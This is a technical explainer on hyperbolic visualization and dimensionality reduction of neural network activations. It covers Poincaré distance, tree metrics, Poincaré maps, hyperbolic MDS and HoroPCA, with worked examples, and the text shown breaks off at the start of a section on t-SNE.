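# Hyperbolic visualization and dimensionality reduction of neural representations

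## Activations, trees and hyperbolic distance

Hyperbolic visualization of neural representations is a family of methods for drawing, compressing or probing the internal states of neural networks in hyperbolic space instead of flat space. Hyperbolic space is curved so that the available room grows exponentially with distance from any point, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with its height. Researchers use it in the hope of seeing hierarchies, such as a taxonomy of animals or the grammar of a sentence, that flat methods blur or miss. Most of the mapping methods come from graph drawing and from single-cell biology, where scientists map thousands of cells by their gene activity. Good results for these methods therefore often concern cells or graphs and may not carry over to neural networks. Another longstanding concern is that hyperbolic space suits trees so well that it might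 make almost any data look like a tree.

### Activations and the flat methods

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector of numbers and outputs another. The vector at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word), is called an activation or hidden state. Researchers collect activations by running inputs through the network and recording these vectors. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) recorded one for every layer and token of their test questions in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 16 layers, so a ten-token question would give 160 vectors. Recording the activations at one layer and one token position for a few thousand inputs gives a cloud of points, one per input, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

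Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to look at such a cloud. It subtracts the mean and finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. It uses no labels, and a plot keeps only the first two directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the use of PCA on networks back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the hidden state of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

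A PCA plot projects activations onto a plane, which can only shrink the distances between them, so points far apart in the plot are far apart in the original space, but points that coincide may not be close. PCA chooses the plane that captures the most variance, which may have little to do with meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports figures for 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In layers 3 to 7, the first component accounted for between 90 and 94 per cent of the variance and the second for less than one per cent, so a PCA plot of those layers would show variation almost entirely along one direction. In untrained copies of the same network, the first component accounted for 4 or 5 per cent.

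A linear probe tests whether a chosen label can be predicted from activations. Training finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that w·h + b predicts the label of each activation h, and the experimenter then checks the predictions on held-out examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in sequence on six batches of facts about people under made-up names. They then trained probes to tell from the activation alone whether a name came from the first batch or the last. The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time on names held out of probe training, and half the time, which is chance, when the experimenters shuffled the labels. Yet the groups overlap substantially in two-dimensional plots of the same activations, so a plot with no visible structure is weak evidence that the activations have none.

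*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a high-capacity probe may learn the task itself instead of exposing structure already in the activations. It also warns against reading too much into a linear probe's failure, since a non-linear probe has recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Both warnings apply to hyperbolic probes, which also read the activations non-linearly.

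### Three things called hierarchy

In a hierarchy of seven words, *animal* is at the top, with *mammal* and *bird* below it. *Dog* and *whale* come under *mammal*, and *owl* and *penguin* under *bird*. Someone who says that a network represents this hierarchy might mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

They might mean that distances between the activations match a tree. Counting steps along the branches, *dog* is 2 from *whale*, 3 from *bird* and 4 from *owl*. Distances that equal path lengths in some tree form a tree metric, which can be tested for without drawing the tree. Any four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree metric, the two largest sums are always equal. For *dog*, *whale*, *owl* and *penguin*, the sums are 4, 8 and 8. Half the largest gap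 between the top two sums, over all sets of four, is the delta-hyperbolicity. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of deviation from perfect tree-like geometry. The corners of a flat square with sides of length 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, so their delta-hyperbolicity is 0.41.

They might instead mean a depth ordering, with *animal* at level 0, *mammal* and *bird* at level 1 and the other four at level 2. This ordering needs only one number per word and doesn't show which words belong together. It can also easily arise by accident. *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026) points out that item popularity can produce an ordering by radius in recommendation systems, and the plot may then look hierarchical. Word frequency could plausibly do the same for language, since general words are often common.

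They might also mean the directed relation between parent and child. For example, every whale is a mammal, but not every mammal is a whale. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for this relation using linear maps from a child's activation to its parent's, such as from Tokyo to Japan. To check that the maps captured which parent each child has, and not just depth, they shuffled the correct answers among parents at the same depth. Accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model, to below 0.02. Because the shuffle preserves every item's depth, a depth ordering alone could not have produced the original accuracy.

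Distances alone can establish only the tree metric. The distance from *dog* to *mammal* equals the distance from *mammal* to *dog*, so it doesn't show which word is more general. Re-rooting the seven-word tree at *dog* puts *mammal* below *dog* and *animal* below *mammal* without changing any path length. The root therefore has to be specified separately. Once it is, the distances determine the rest of the hierarchy, provided the tree metric is exact and no node is missing. A word's depth is its distance from the root, and its parent is the neighbour one step nearer to the root.

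With real activations the fit is never exact, and a probe can recover distance well but depth poorly. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe for tree distance and another for depth on language models that were finding paths through small binary trees. When they tested both probes on deeper trees, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation with true depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Their guess, which is consistent with the seven-word example, is that a model can get pairwise distance from local geometry, whereas absolute depth needs a stable reference to the root.

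### Distance in the Poincaré disk

Flat space has trouble with trees for a reason that the seven words already show. *Mammal* is one step from each of *dog*, *whale* and *animal*, and those three are two steps from each other. In flat space, *mammal* would then have to lie exactly halfway between *dog* and *whale*, and also exactly halfway between *dog* and *animal*. That puts *whale* and *animal* on the same spot, when they should be 2 apart. Extra dimensions do not help. (The structural probe, a linear map trained so that squared Euclidean distances match distances in a sentence's syntax tree, gets round the obstacle by squaring.)

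The Poincaré disk is a map of the hyperbolic plane inside a circle of radius 1, and the Poincaré ball is its counterpart in more dimensions. Like a flat map of the globe, it gets lengths wrong, in this case by shrinking them towards the edge. A short step taken at Euclidean radius ‖x‖ has a true length of 2/(1 − ‖x‖²) times its length on the page. The factor is 2 at the centre, about 10.5 at radius 0.9 and about 100 at radius 0.99. The edge itself is infinitely far away. Shortest paths are straight lines through the centre or arcs that meet the edge at right angles. The distance between two points, in the form that Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used to embed taxonomies, is

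d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ).

From the centre this reduces to d(0, x) = ln((1 + ‖x‖)/(1 − ‖x‖)).

Put two points at Euclidean radius 0.9, at right angles to each other as seen from the centre. Each lies ln 19 = 2.94 from the centre. For the distance between them, ‖x − y‖² is 1.62 and each factor in the denominator is 0.19, so the formula gives arcosh(90.75), about 5.20. A trip from one to the other through the centre would cost 5.89. In flat geometry two points 2.94 from the centre at right angles would be only 4.16 apart. The same calculation at other radii gives:

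| Euclidean radius in the disk | Distance from centre | Distance between the points | Trip through the centre | Flat distance for the same radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.285 | 0.40 | 0.284 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 4.16 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 7.49 |

The direct path between the two points is shorter than the path through the centre by about 0.69, both at radius 0.9 and at radius 0.99. In flat space the difference would grow in proportion to the radius. Alvarado shows more generally that for points at distances r and s from the centre, with a fixed angle θ between them, the distance approaches r + s + 2 ln(sin(θ/2)) as both move outward. The last term does not depend on r or s, so it becomes negligible relative to r + s. The direct path is then almost as long as the path through the centre, much as in a tree, where the path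 from *dog* to *whale* goes through *mammal*. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) singles this out as the property that lets hyperbolic space represent trees, and it holds for arbitrarily small angles, given enough radius.

The other half of the explanation is that hyperbolic space has enough room for a tree's nodes, even when their number grows exponentially with depth. A hyperbolic circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r and area 2π(cosh r − 1), which both grow roughly like eʳ. At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000, compared with 63 in the flat plane. A tree in which every node has two children has 1,024 nodes at depth 10. Spaced evenly around the flat circle, these nodes would be about 0.06 units apart, and the spacing would shrink at each deeper level. Around the hyperbolic circle, they would be about 68 units apart.

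None of this gives the disk a direction. Nickel and Kiela note that their distance is symmetric and that the hierarchy in their layout rests solely on distance from the origin. When they wanted to score how far u is a kind of v, distance was not enough, and they multiplied it by a term that compares the two radii:

score = −(1 + α(‖v‖ − ‖u‖)) d(u, v), with α = 1,000.

The score penalizes pairs in which the general term is not nearer the centre, so the centre acts as the root of the tree.

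Activations do not arrive with positions in a disk, and their lengths can be anything. The usual way in is the exponential map at the origin, which Patil and colleagues write as

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖.

The map keeps the direction of v and compresses its length to below 1. A vector of length 0.1 goes to radius 0.0997, one of length 1 to 0.76, and one of length 3 to 0.995. In this convention, the hyperbolic distance of the result from the centre is exactly 2‖v‖, so distances along a ray from the centre are doubled, and only distances between points on different rays are distorted. A vector of length 10 goes so close to the edge that single-precision arithmetic rounds its radius to 1, which is outside the space. Raw activations may therefore need rescaling first, and the choice of scale matters a great deal.

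### Curvature and the dimensionless radius

The unit disk has curvature −1. For a general curvature −c the ball has radius 1/√c, and the distance, as *Language Models as Ontology Encoders* (2025) writes it out (with κ in place of c), becomes

d(x, y) = (1/√c) · arcosh( 1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / ((1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²)) ).

In terms of the rescaled points √c·x and √c·y, the arcosh is the one from the unit disk, so changing the curvature only changes the unit of length. For example, points 10 units from the centre at c = 0.01 form the same arrangement as points 1 unit from the centre at c = 1, with every distance ten times as long. Both sets have the same dimensionless radius, which is the distance from the origin multiplied by √c. This radius determines how hyperbolic the occupied region is, so a reported curvature means little without it.

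Alvarado's formula for circles shows how quickly the effect grows with radius. At dimensionless radius u, a circle is longer than its flat counterpart by the factor sinh(u)/u, which is close to 1 + u²/6 when u is small. The excess is 0.2 per cent at u = 0.1, 4 per cent at 0.5 and 17.5 per cent at 1, and at 3 the circle is more than three times as long as its flat counterpart. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, treat anything under 10 per cent as locally flat, which puts the limit at about u = 0.76. They print 0.84 because they measure the radius by a coordinate of the Lorentz model, a different coordinate system for the same space, and that coordinate is slightly larger than the distance. The difference is also small in the top row of the table, where two points at Euclidean radius 0.1 are 0.285 apart, compared with 0.284 in flat geometry.

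Near the centre, the exponential map has almost no effect. In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) examined four designs that place images and captions in hyperbolic space. In all four, training drove the curvature to the lowest value allowed, and the points stayed where the map barely changes distances. Removing the map after training changed average classification accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points. These points came from models trained with a hyperbolic objective, not from activations that a researcher mapped afterwards. The same arithmetic applies to mapped activations, but there the researcher chooses the scale. Multiplying the activations by a small number before mapping gives a nearly flat picture, while multiplying them by a large one makes the shortest path between any two distant points pass close to the centre.

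Any finite tree fits in the hyperbolic plane with distortion as small as one likes, if one first multiplies all its edge lengths by a large enough factor. De Sa and colleagues, who build on a construction by Rik Sarkar, define worst-case distortion as the largest ratio of layout distance to tree distance, divided by the smallest such ratio, so that 1 is perfect. Their formula gives a factor that is sufficient but may be larger than necessary. For the seven words and a distortion of at most 1.1, it gives edges about 14 units long. That would place *dog*, *whale*, *owl* and *penguin* within a trillionth of the disk's edge, too close for a reader to tell them from the border.

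Computers also have numerical trouble near the boundary. De Sa and colleagues estimate that storing a distance of d takes roughly d bits, and their two-dimensional layout of WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, needed almost 500 bits per number. With ten dimensions, 32 bits were enough. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) describe the same tradeoff, in which a larger scaling factor makes better use of the curvature but a smaller one avoids the numerical trouble. Hyperbolic pictures that people can read usually lack some of the fidelity that the theorem guarantees.

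### Revealing a hierarchy or imposing one

The theorem also shows only that a tree has a good layout, not that a good-looking layout must come from a tree. Four points at the corners of a square, for example, have no real hierarchy. In flat space their delta-hyperbolicity, which is lower when distances are more tree-like, is 29 per cent of the diagonal. When the points are placed in the disk at Euclidean radius 0.9, it drops to 12 per cent, and at 0.99 it is under 7 per cent. Moving the points outward makes their distances more tree-like without adding any hierarchy.

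A picture can reveal a hierarchy only if the structure is in the activations before the mapping. A paper that claims to reveal one should specify which of the three meanings applies and show that the layout agrees with distances, depths or parents that the method did not receive as input. The same method should also give a visibly poorer tree on null data, meaning data with no hierarchy or with shuffled labels. A comparison with a flat method of similar capacity matters as well, because if PCA or a linear probe recovers the same structure, the curvature has added little beyond a nicer drawing.

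Researchers can impose a hierarchy without meaning to in several ways. The scale can create one, as with the square. Hyperbolic geometry also leaves the choice of centre free, and that choice determines what looks like the root. A flexible probe can learn the tree from its labels. Distances can also correlate with a taxonomy without reflecting its levels. Kim and colleagues observe that the correlation may come entirely from the angles between points and not from their radius, in which case related words sit together but nothing encodes depth.

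Testing whether the network uses the structure requires an intervention. Alvarado writes that a plot of a trained embedding can reveal a hierarchy without showing how much the network relied on curvature to compute it. Similarly, Sakata and colleagues' linear maps often identified the right parent in Qwen3 14B, one of their models, but pushing the activations along the corresponding directions seldom changed the model's answer. An earlier question about the plots, and one that is simpler to ask, is how much of the tree would still have appeared if the activations had contained no tree structure.

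## Maps that preserve distances: Poincaré maps and hyperbolic versions of scaling and PCA

Poincaré maps take ordinary vectors as input, hyperbolic multidimensional scaling takes a table of distances, and HoroPCA takes points that already have positions in hyperbolic space. The original tests of these methods used data from cells and graphs, not neural networks.

### Computing a Poincaré map

Klimovskaia, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data*, wanted to recover how immature cells branch into specialized types. Their input is one vector per cell, usually of gene activity, and their output is one point per cell in the Poincaré disk. (In nonlinear dynamics the same name belongs to a standard plot of a system's behaviour, the kind that *Poincaré Vision Transformer, a foundational model to analyze Poincaré maps* (2026) deals with.)

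The method first builds a graph. Two cells get an edge if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, by Euclidean distance or another metric such as cosine distance. The edge has weight

w(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is near 1 for cells much closer than σ and near 0 for cells much further apart. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the method joins the two closest pieces by the shortest available edge and repeats until one piece remains. Otherwise nothing would fix where one piece lies relative to another. The price is that clusters with nothing to do with each other still end up in a single connected picture.

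Next come proximities between all pairs of cells, including pairs with no edge. Write A for the matrix of edge weights, D for the diagonal matrix of its row sums, and L = D − A. The proximities are

P = (I + L)⁻¹.

Each row of P sums to 1. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that a random spanning forest (a set of trees that together cover the graph) has j in the tree rooted at i. Klimovskaia and colleagues preferred this index to plain shortest paths because it raises the similarity of points that lie on many shortest paths, and such points are likely to be near the root. The method therefore makes an assumption about roots before it uses any hyperbolic geometry.

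In the seven-word tree with every edge weighted 1, the *dog* row of P has values of 0.60 for *dog* itself, 0.19 for *mammal*, 0.095 for *whale*, 0.071 for *animal*, 0.024 for *bird* and 0.012 each for *owl* and *penguin*. *Whale* and *animal* have different proximities to *dog*, although both are two steps away. A Poincaré map therefore isn't designed to reproduce exact path lengths, even when the data form a perfect tree.

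The third step places the points. For a candidate layout y, the method turns hyperbolic distances d into proximities,

qᵢⱼ = exp(−d(yᵢ, yⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp(−d(yᵢ, yₖ)/γ),

and minimizes the mismatch with P, summed over all points:

loss = Σᵢ [ KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ) ], where KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is large when cells that are close in the data are far apart in the layout, and the second is large when unrelated cells are close together. The optimizer is a version of gradient descent adapted to the disk. It keeps every point inside the disk and takes shorter steps near the edge, where a small move on the page covers a long hyperbolic distance.

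If row i matched exactly, the distance from i to j would be γ ln(pᵢᵢ/pᵢⱼ). For *dog* and *animal*, this is 2.12γ from the *dog* row and 1.79γ from the *animal* row. Distance is symmetric, so no layout can match both rows exactly. Every target distance is proportional to γ while the curvature stays at −1, so a larger γ pushes the points outward, which raises the dimensionless radius and makes the picture more hyperbolic.

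The other two settings, k and σ, change the graph. A larger k links each cell to more neighbors, and a larger σ gives longer edges more weight. Klimovskaia and colleagues suggest 15 to 30 for k and 1 or 2 for both σ and γ. They found that k matters a good deal, σ and γ have a small effect on their quality scores, and the random starting positions hardly matter.

An optional last step moves a chosen root to the centre without changing any distance. Every point x goes to

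τ(x, v) = [ (1 + 2⟨v, x⟩ + ‖x‖²) v + (1 − ‖v‖²) x ] / (1 + 2⟨v, x⟩ + ‖v‖²‖x‖²),

with v equal to minus the root's position. Distance from the centre then serves as "pseudotime", an estimate of how far a cell has developed. Clustering the cells by angle gives candidate lineages.

The root has to come from outside knowledge. Klimovskaia and colleagues write plainly that cells near the centre "do not necessarily belong to the root of the hierarchy". They expect points with short distances to many others to land there, and those are often early cells but need not be. The seven words show how fragile this is. Averaged over the other six words, the target distance is 1.56γ from *animal* and 1.67γ from *mammal*, so *animal* is only just the more central. Add *cat* as a third mammal and the averages become 1.68γ and 1.53γ. Now *mammal* is the more central word, though nothing about the hierarchy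 above it has changed. (The loss contains only distances, so strictly it doesn't fix a centre at all.)

### Scoring a layout by its neighbourhoods

To compare layouts, Klimovskaia and colleagues used two scores from *Scale-independent quality criteria for dimensionality reduction* (Lee and Verleysen, 2010). Both are based on Q(K), the average fraction of a point's K nearest neighbours in the original data that are also among its K nearest neighbours in the layout. A random layout of N points would score about K/(N − 1), and K_max is the neighbourhood size at which Q(K) exceeds this baseline by the most. Q_local is the average of Q(K) up to K_max, and Q_global is the average from K_max onward.

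Q_local and Q_global both run from 0 to 1, but by Lee and Verleysen's formulas, a random layout has a Q_global of at least about 0.5. In one of their examples, two methods flatten a hollow sphere of 1,000 points. Sammon's mapping, an older distance-preserving method, squashes the two hemispheres on top of each other and gets a Q_local of 0.53 and a Q_global of 0.81. A random layout with the same K_max would get 0.04 and 0.54. Curvilinear component analysis gets 0.98 and 0.84 even though it tears the sphere and lays the halves side by side, so a layout can score very well and still contain a cut that isn't in the data.

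K_max also differs between layouts, so Q_local averages over neighbourhoods of up to 86 points for the squashed sphere but covers only the single nearest neighbour for the torn one. Since the scores use only the order of distances, they depend on the distance the experimenter chose for the original data.

Klimovskaia and colleagues measured distances along shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 20. This is reasonable for cells that develop along continuous paths, but it favours methods that use such a graph, including their own, over PCA, which does not.

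### The single-cell results

The competing methods were PCA and nine others, including t-SNE and UMAP, which focus on keeping neighbours together, and diffusion maps, which are designed to follow gradual change. They were tested on measurements from real animals and on synthetic cells, whose true branching is known because they were simulated from known dynamical systems. Each method was run with several settings and three random seeds, and the main comparison shows its best result.

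PCA did well on datasets with simple trajectories, but Poincaré maps did clearly better on the two datasets with the most branches, from planarian flatworms and the roundworm *C. elegans*. Klimovskaia and colleagues also say that, by this measure, theirs was the only method to show the correct branching on every dataset. But the measure only tests whether neighbourhoods are preserved, and a method could preserve them while drawing the branches in the wrong order.

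Some of their visual comparisons are more informative. In a dataset of mouse blood progenitors, a small group of lymphoid cells stood apart in the Poincaré map and in t-SNE but disappeared in UMAP. The same Poincaré map put neutrophils downstream of monocytes, whereas the textbook tree puts the two at the same level. Klimovskaia and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to faulty cluster labels, as an earlier analysis had. They may well be right, but readers of hyperbolic plots should note that they trusted the layout over the accepted hierarchy.

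For *C. elegans* they mapped 40,000 randomly chosen cells, reduced to 100 principal components, with k = 15, σ = 2 and γ = 3. Mature cell types lay towards the border. The germline cells split into two groups, one near the border and one near cells from young embryos. The root was a random cell from the second group. Distance from the root agreed fairly well with embryo age, except at the earliest ages, but there was a lot of scatter. Embryo age was not an input to the layout, so this agreement is evidence of a depth ordering, though knowledge of age guided the choice of root.

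The mouse blood study shows how much the choice of root can matter. Its cells came from embryos between day 7 and day 8.25, sorted by stage, with the primitive streak the earliest. An earlier analysis had started from a cluster of "mesodermal" cells, which Klimovskaia and colleagues argued contradicts the physical order of the stages. They moved the root to a primitive-streak cell outside that cluster, picking the outermost one by eye. The root they chose was therefore at the outside of its group, not in the middle of the map.

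With the new root, pseudotime matched the stages much better than the earlier ordering had. The check is partly circular, since the root came from the earliest stage and the ordering was then judged against the stages. It also changes the method and the root together. Klimovskaia and colleagues report pseudotime results generally comparable with those of the older method, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the new root. They conclude that cells may commit to becoming blood or vessel lining at the primitive streak, earlier than others had thought, and they treat such conclusions as hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

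### Hyperbolic multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) computes positions from pairwise distances. For example, it recovers a map of cities, up to rotation and reflection, from the distance between every pair. For Euclidean distances, this amounts to solving an eigenvalue problem and is equivalent to PCA. De Sa and colleagues found the hyperbolic counterpart, which they call h-MDS.

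It is simplest in the Lorentz model, where a point has ordinary coordinates x and one extra coordinate x₀ = √(1 + ‖x‖²), and distances obey

cosh d(x, y) = x₀y₀ − x·y.

Hyperbolic scaling replaces each entry of the distance matrix with its hyperbolic cosine, giving a matrix Y. If the distances come from hyperbolic points, Y equals uuᵀ − XXᵀ, where u lists the extra coordinates and the rows of X are the positions. When the points are suitably centred, u is an eigenvector of Y, its eigenvalue is the only positive one, and the leading eigenvectors of −Y give X. Dividing each row x by 1 + √(1 + ‖x‖²) moves it into the Poincaré ball.

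We can check the method on two points at distance 2. Y has 1 on the diagonal and cosh 2 = 3.76 elsewhere. The leading eigenvalue of −Y is 2.76, which gives coordinates of ±1.175, or ±0.46 in the Poincaré disk. Each point is then 1 from the centre and 2 from the other, which matches the original distance.

The hyperbolic cosine also causes numerical problems. It turns a distance of 10 into about 11,000 and a distance of 20 into about 240 million, so long distances dominate the calculation and rounding errors obscure the short ones. De Sa and colleagues compared h-MDS with ordinary PCA on different kinds of graphs, taking the best result from layouts of 2 to 200 dimensions. They measured average distortion, which is the mean relative error in distance (0 is perfect), and mean average precision (MAP), which measures whether a node's neighbours in the graph are also its nearest points in the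 layout (1 is perfect).

| Graph | Distortion, h-MDS | Distortion, PCA | MAP, h-MDS | MAP, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, 40 nodes | 0.077 | 0.496 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evolutionary tree of mosses, 344 | 0.039 | 0.746 | 0.675 | 1.0 |
| PhD advisers and students, 1,025 | 0.149 | 0.708 | 0.463 | 0.541 |
| Diseases, 516 | 0.111 | 0.595 | 0.949 | 0.999 |
| Physics co-authors, 4,158 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.710 | 0.738 |

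The hyperbolic layouts preserve distances far better than PCA in every graph except the dense co-author network, where the two are nearly equal. PCA preserves neighbours as well as or better than the hyperbolic layouts in every graph. De Sa and colleagues traced the hyperbolic layouts' loss on neighbours to limited numerical precision, since a solver with 512 bits per number got a perfect MAP. So which geometry seems to fit a dataset can depend on whether the score measures long or short distances.

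Reducing data to two dimensions is harder in hyperbolic space than in flat space. In flat space, PCA can drop its weakest components and the remaining ones are still the best possible. De Sa and colleagues show that this may fail in hyperbolic space, and that the search for a better subspace can get stuck at a suboptimal one, even with four points in a disk.

h-MDS remains in use for graphs. *A Theoretical Perspective on Link Prediction Heuristics* (2026), for instance, runs it on tree-structured data with a new graph distance to improve MAP. For pictures, many researchers skip the eigenvalue problem and adjust the positions directly. Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk*, minimize the average squared difference between input distances and hyperbolic ones, using a version of the Adam optimizer adapted to curved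 space. Their data are human descriptions of smells: 480 rating profiles from three people, and 4,983 molecules that experts had tagged with words such as *fruity*. They say outright that they do not offer the map as evidence that neural representations of smell are hyperbolic.

Their results show that radius need not indicate depth in a hierarchy. In the rating data, profiles spread more evenly over many descriptors lay nearer the centre (the correlation between spread and radius was −0.77). Among the tagged molecules, those with more tags lay further out (correlation 0.87). A plausible cause of both correlations is vector length, which also varies among activations. A molecule with K tags is a vector of length √K, so one with many tags tends to be far from the others. A profile with every rating near zero is a short vector and counts as evenly spread.

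Since the loss contains no scale factor, the units of the input also determine how hyperbolic the layout becomes. *Manify* (Chlenski, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library that places graphs or distance matrices in hyperbolic, flat or spherical spaces. Its example divides all distances by the largest one before fitting a spherical space. Reusing that code for a hyperbolic space of curvature −1 would set a target layout about one unit across, and at that size the geometry is almost flat.

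### HoroPCA

*HoroPCA* (Chami, Gu and colleagues, 2021) starts one stage later, with data that already lie in a Poincaré ball of, say, ten dimensions, and reduces them to two.

The obvious approach is tangent PCA, which finds the mean of the points, records each point's direction and distance from that mean, and runs ordinary PCA on the resulting flat vectors. This preserves distances from the mean but shortens distances between points on different rays. Tangent PCA therefore chooses its directions from data whose longest distances have already been shortened.

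Principal geodesic analysis stays in the curved space and moves each point to the nearest point of a chosen subspace. In flat space, this projection preserves the distance between two points on a line parallel to the subspace, but in hyperbolic space, Chami and colleagues prove that it shortens any path that stays at least r from the subspace by a factor of at least cosh r, which is about 10 at r = 3.

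HoroPCA avoids this by redefining direction. A direction is an ideal point p, meaning a point on the edge of the ball. In place of the dot product, the coordinate of x in that direction is the Busemann function

B_p(x) = ln( ‖p − x‖² / (1 − ‖x‖²) ).

The Busemann function measures how much further x is from p than the centre is. This difference is finite even though both distances are infinite. If p is at the right-hand edge of the disk, a point at radius 0.9 towards p has coordinate −2.94, and one on the opposite side has +2.94. A point at radius 0.9 straight up has +2.25, whereas the dot product would give 0, because the path from that point to p first goes most of the way back towards the centre.

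Points with equal coordinates form a horosphere, which in the disk is a circle touching the edge at p. To project onto a line that runs to p, HoroPCA slides each point along its horosphere until the point reaches the line. Suppose two points are 2 apart on another line to p, and lie 3.0 and 1.1 from the target line. Sliding keeps them exactly 2 apart, while moving each to its nearest point on the target line would leave them 0.21 apart.

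A two-dimensional picture uses two ideal points. The projection rotates each data point around the line joining them until it reaches the plane of the picture, which leaves its distance to every point on that line unchanged. The projection discards the angle of rotation, so points that started on different sides of the line can end up misleadingly close.

The algorithm picks the ideal points one at a time, each time maximizing the average squared distance between the projected points. Chami and colleagues prove that the projected distances don't depend on where in the ball the subspace sits. Principal geodesic analysis lacks this property, and when they added noise to its base point, its average distortion on the balanced tree rose from 0.63 to 0.87.

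For the benchmark, they placed four of the same graphs in a ten-dimensional ball and reduced them to two dimensions. The table gives average distortion relative to the ten-dimensional layout.

| Graph | PCA | Tangent PCA | Principal geodesic analysis | h-MDS | HoroPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Evolutionary tree | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
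| Diseases | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| PhD advisers | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

HoroPCA had the lowest distortion on all four datasets. The next lowest overall was a hyperbolic autoencoder, a small network trained to compress and restore the points, with distortion between 0.18 and 0.37. h-MDS did far worse on the evolutionary tree and the advisers than in De Sa and colleagues' table, where it had up to 200 dimensions and took the graph's own distances as input.

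The HoroPCA paper also reduces a ten-dimensional layout of the mammals in WordNet. HoroPCA's distortion was 0.078, against 0.534 for principal geodesic analysis, and its plot shows chains such as *feline*, *cat* and *Burmese cat*. The layout came from an algorithm trained on the taxonomy itself, so this result shows that HoroPCA loses little of an existing tree. It doesn't show whether HoroPCA can find a tree in raw vectors.

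### Using activations as input

Of these methods, HoroPCA is the one used in neural network research, where several recent papers on trained models include figures made with it. Klimovskaia and colleagues tested Poincaré maps only on cell data, though they note that the method can take any data that t-SNE can. *Poincaré maps for visualization of large protein families* applies it to protein sequences. De Sa and colleagues tested h-MDS on graphs.

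It is mathematically possible to run a Poincaré map on activations, but the default settings would need attention. For data with more than 100 dimensions, Klimovskaia and colleagues recommend first reducing to 50–100 principal components, so the map can't show structure that PCA discards. In layers like those of Pythia-160M, where one component dominates the variance, that component could also dominate the choice of neighbours. Using cosine distance or rescaling the features might help.

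The kernel width σ is easier to get badly wrong. If neighbouring activations are 10 apart and σ is 1, every edge has a weight of about 10⁻²². P is then practically the identity matrix, so each point resembles only itself and the layout has no neighbourhood structure to preserve. Activation lengths can change from layer to layer, so a σ that works at one layer may fail at another.

Dataset size is also a limit, because P has an entry for every pair of points. At single precision, it takes 6.4 gigabytes for 40,000 points and 40 gigabytes for 100,000. *Uncovering Developmental Lineages from Single-cell Data with Contrastive Poincaré Maps* presents a variant for larger data and reports that every competing method failed on 100,000 cells because of the pairwise distances. A reader commenting on the preprint objected, with some justification, that people routinely use t-SNE and UMAP at that size.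 Poincaré maps and h-MDS are also hard to extend to new points, because they assign positions only to the points they were given. HoroPCA instead learns a projection that a researcher can fit on one set of activations and apply to another.

h-MDS needs only a distance matrix, and any distance between activations will do. The usual choice is Euclidean, and then the input is flat by construction. Whatever looks hyperbolic in the result has to come from how those flat distances are arranged and from the scale at which they enter.

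HoroPCA works on points in the ball, so the activations must first be mapped there, normally with the exponential map at the origin. HoroPCA then preserves any distortion this map introduced. If the activations are scaled down far enough first, the Busemann coordinate is roughly −2 times the dot product with p, and HoroPCA gives nearly the same picture as PCA. If they are scaled up, the distortion score can be low even if much of the tree in the plot came from the scaling, because the score compares the plot with the points in the ball, not with the original activations.

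## Maps that preserve neighbours: t-SNE and UMAP in hyperbolic space

Hyperbolic scaling and HoroPCA are designed to reproduce distances, including long ones. t-SNE and UMAP are designed only to keep each point close to its neighbours in the original data. Both normally produce flat plots, but both also have hyperbolic versions. Adapting them takes little more than a new distance formula, but some design choices that suit flat plots work badly in the hyperbolic plane, and two published versions also used a wrong gradient.

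### How t-SNE works

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, turns distances into probabilities. It centres a Gaussian on each data point xᵢ and computes how likely xᵢ would be to pick each other point as its neighbour:

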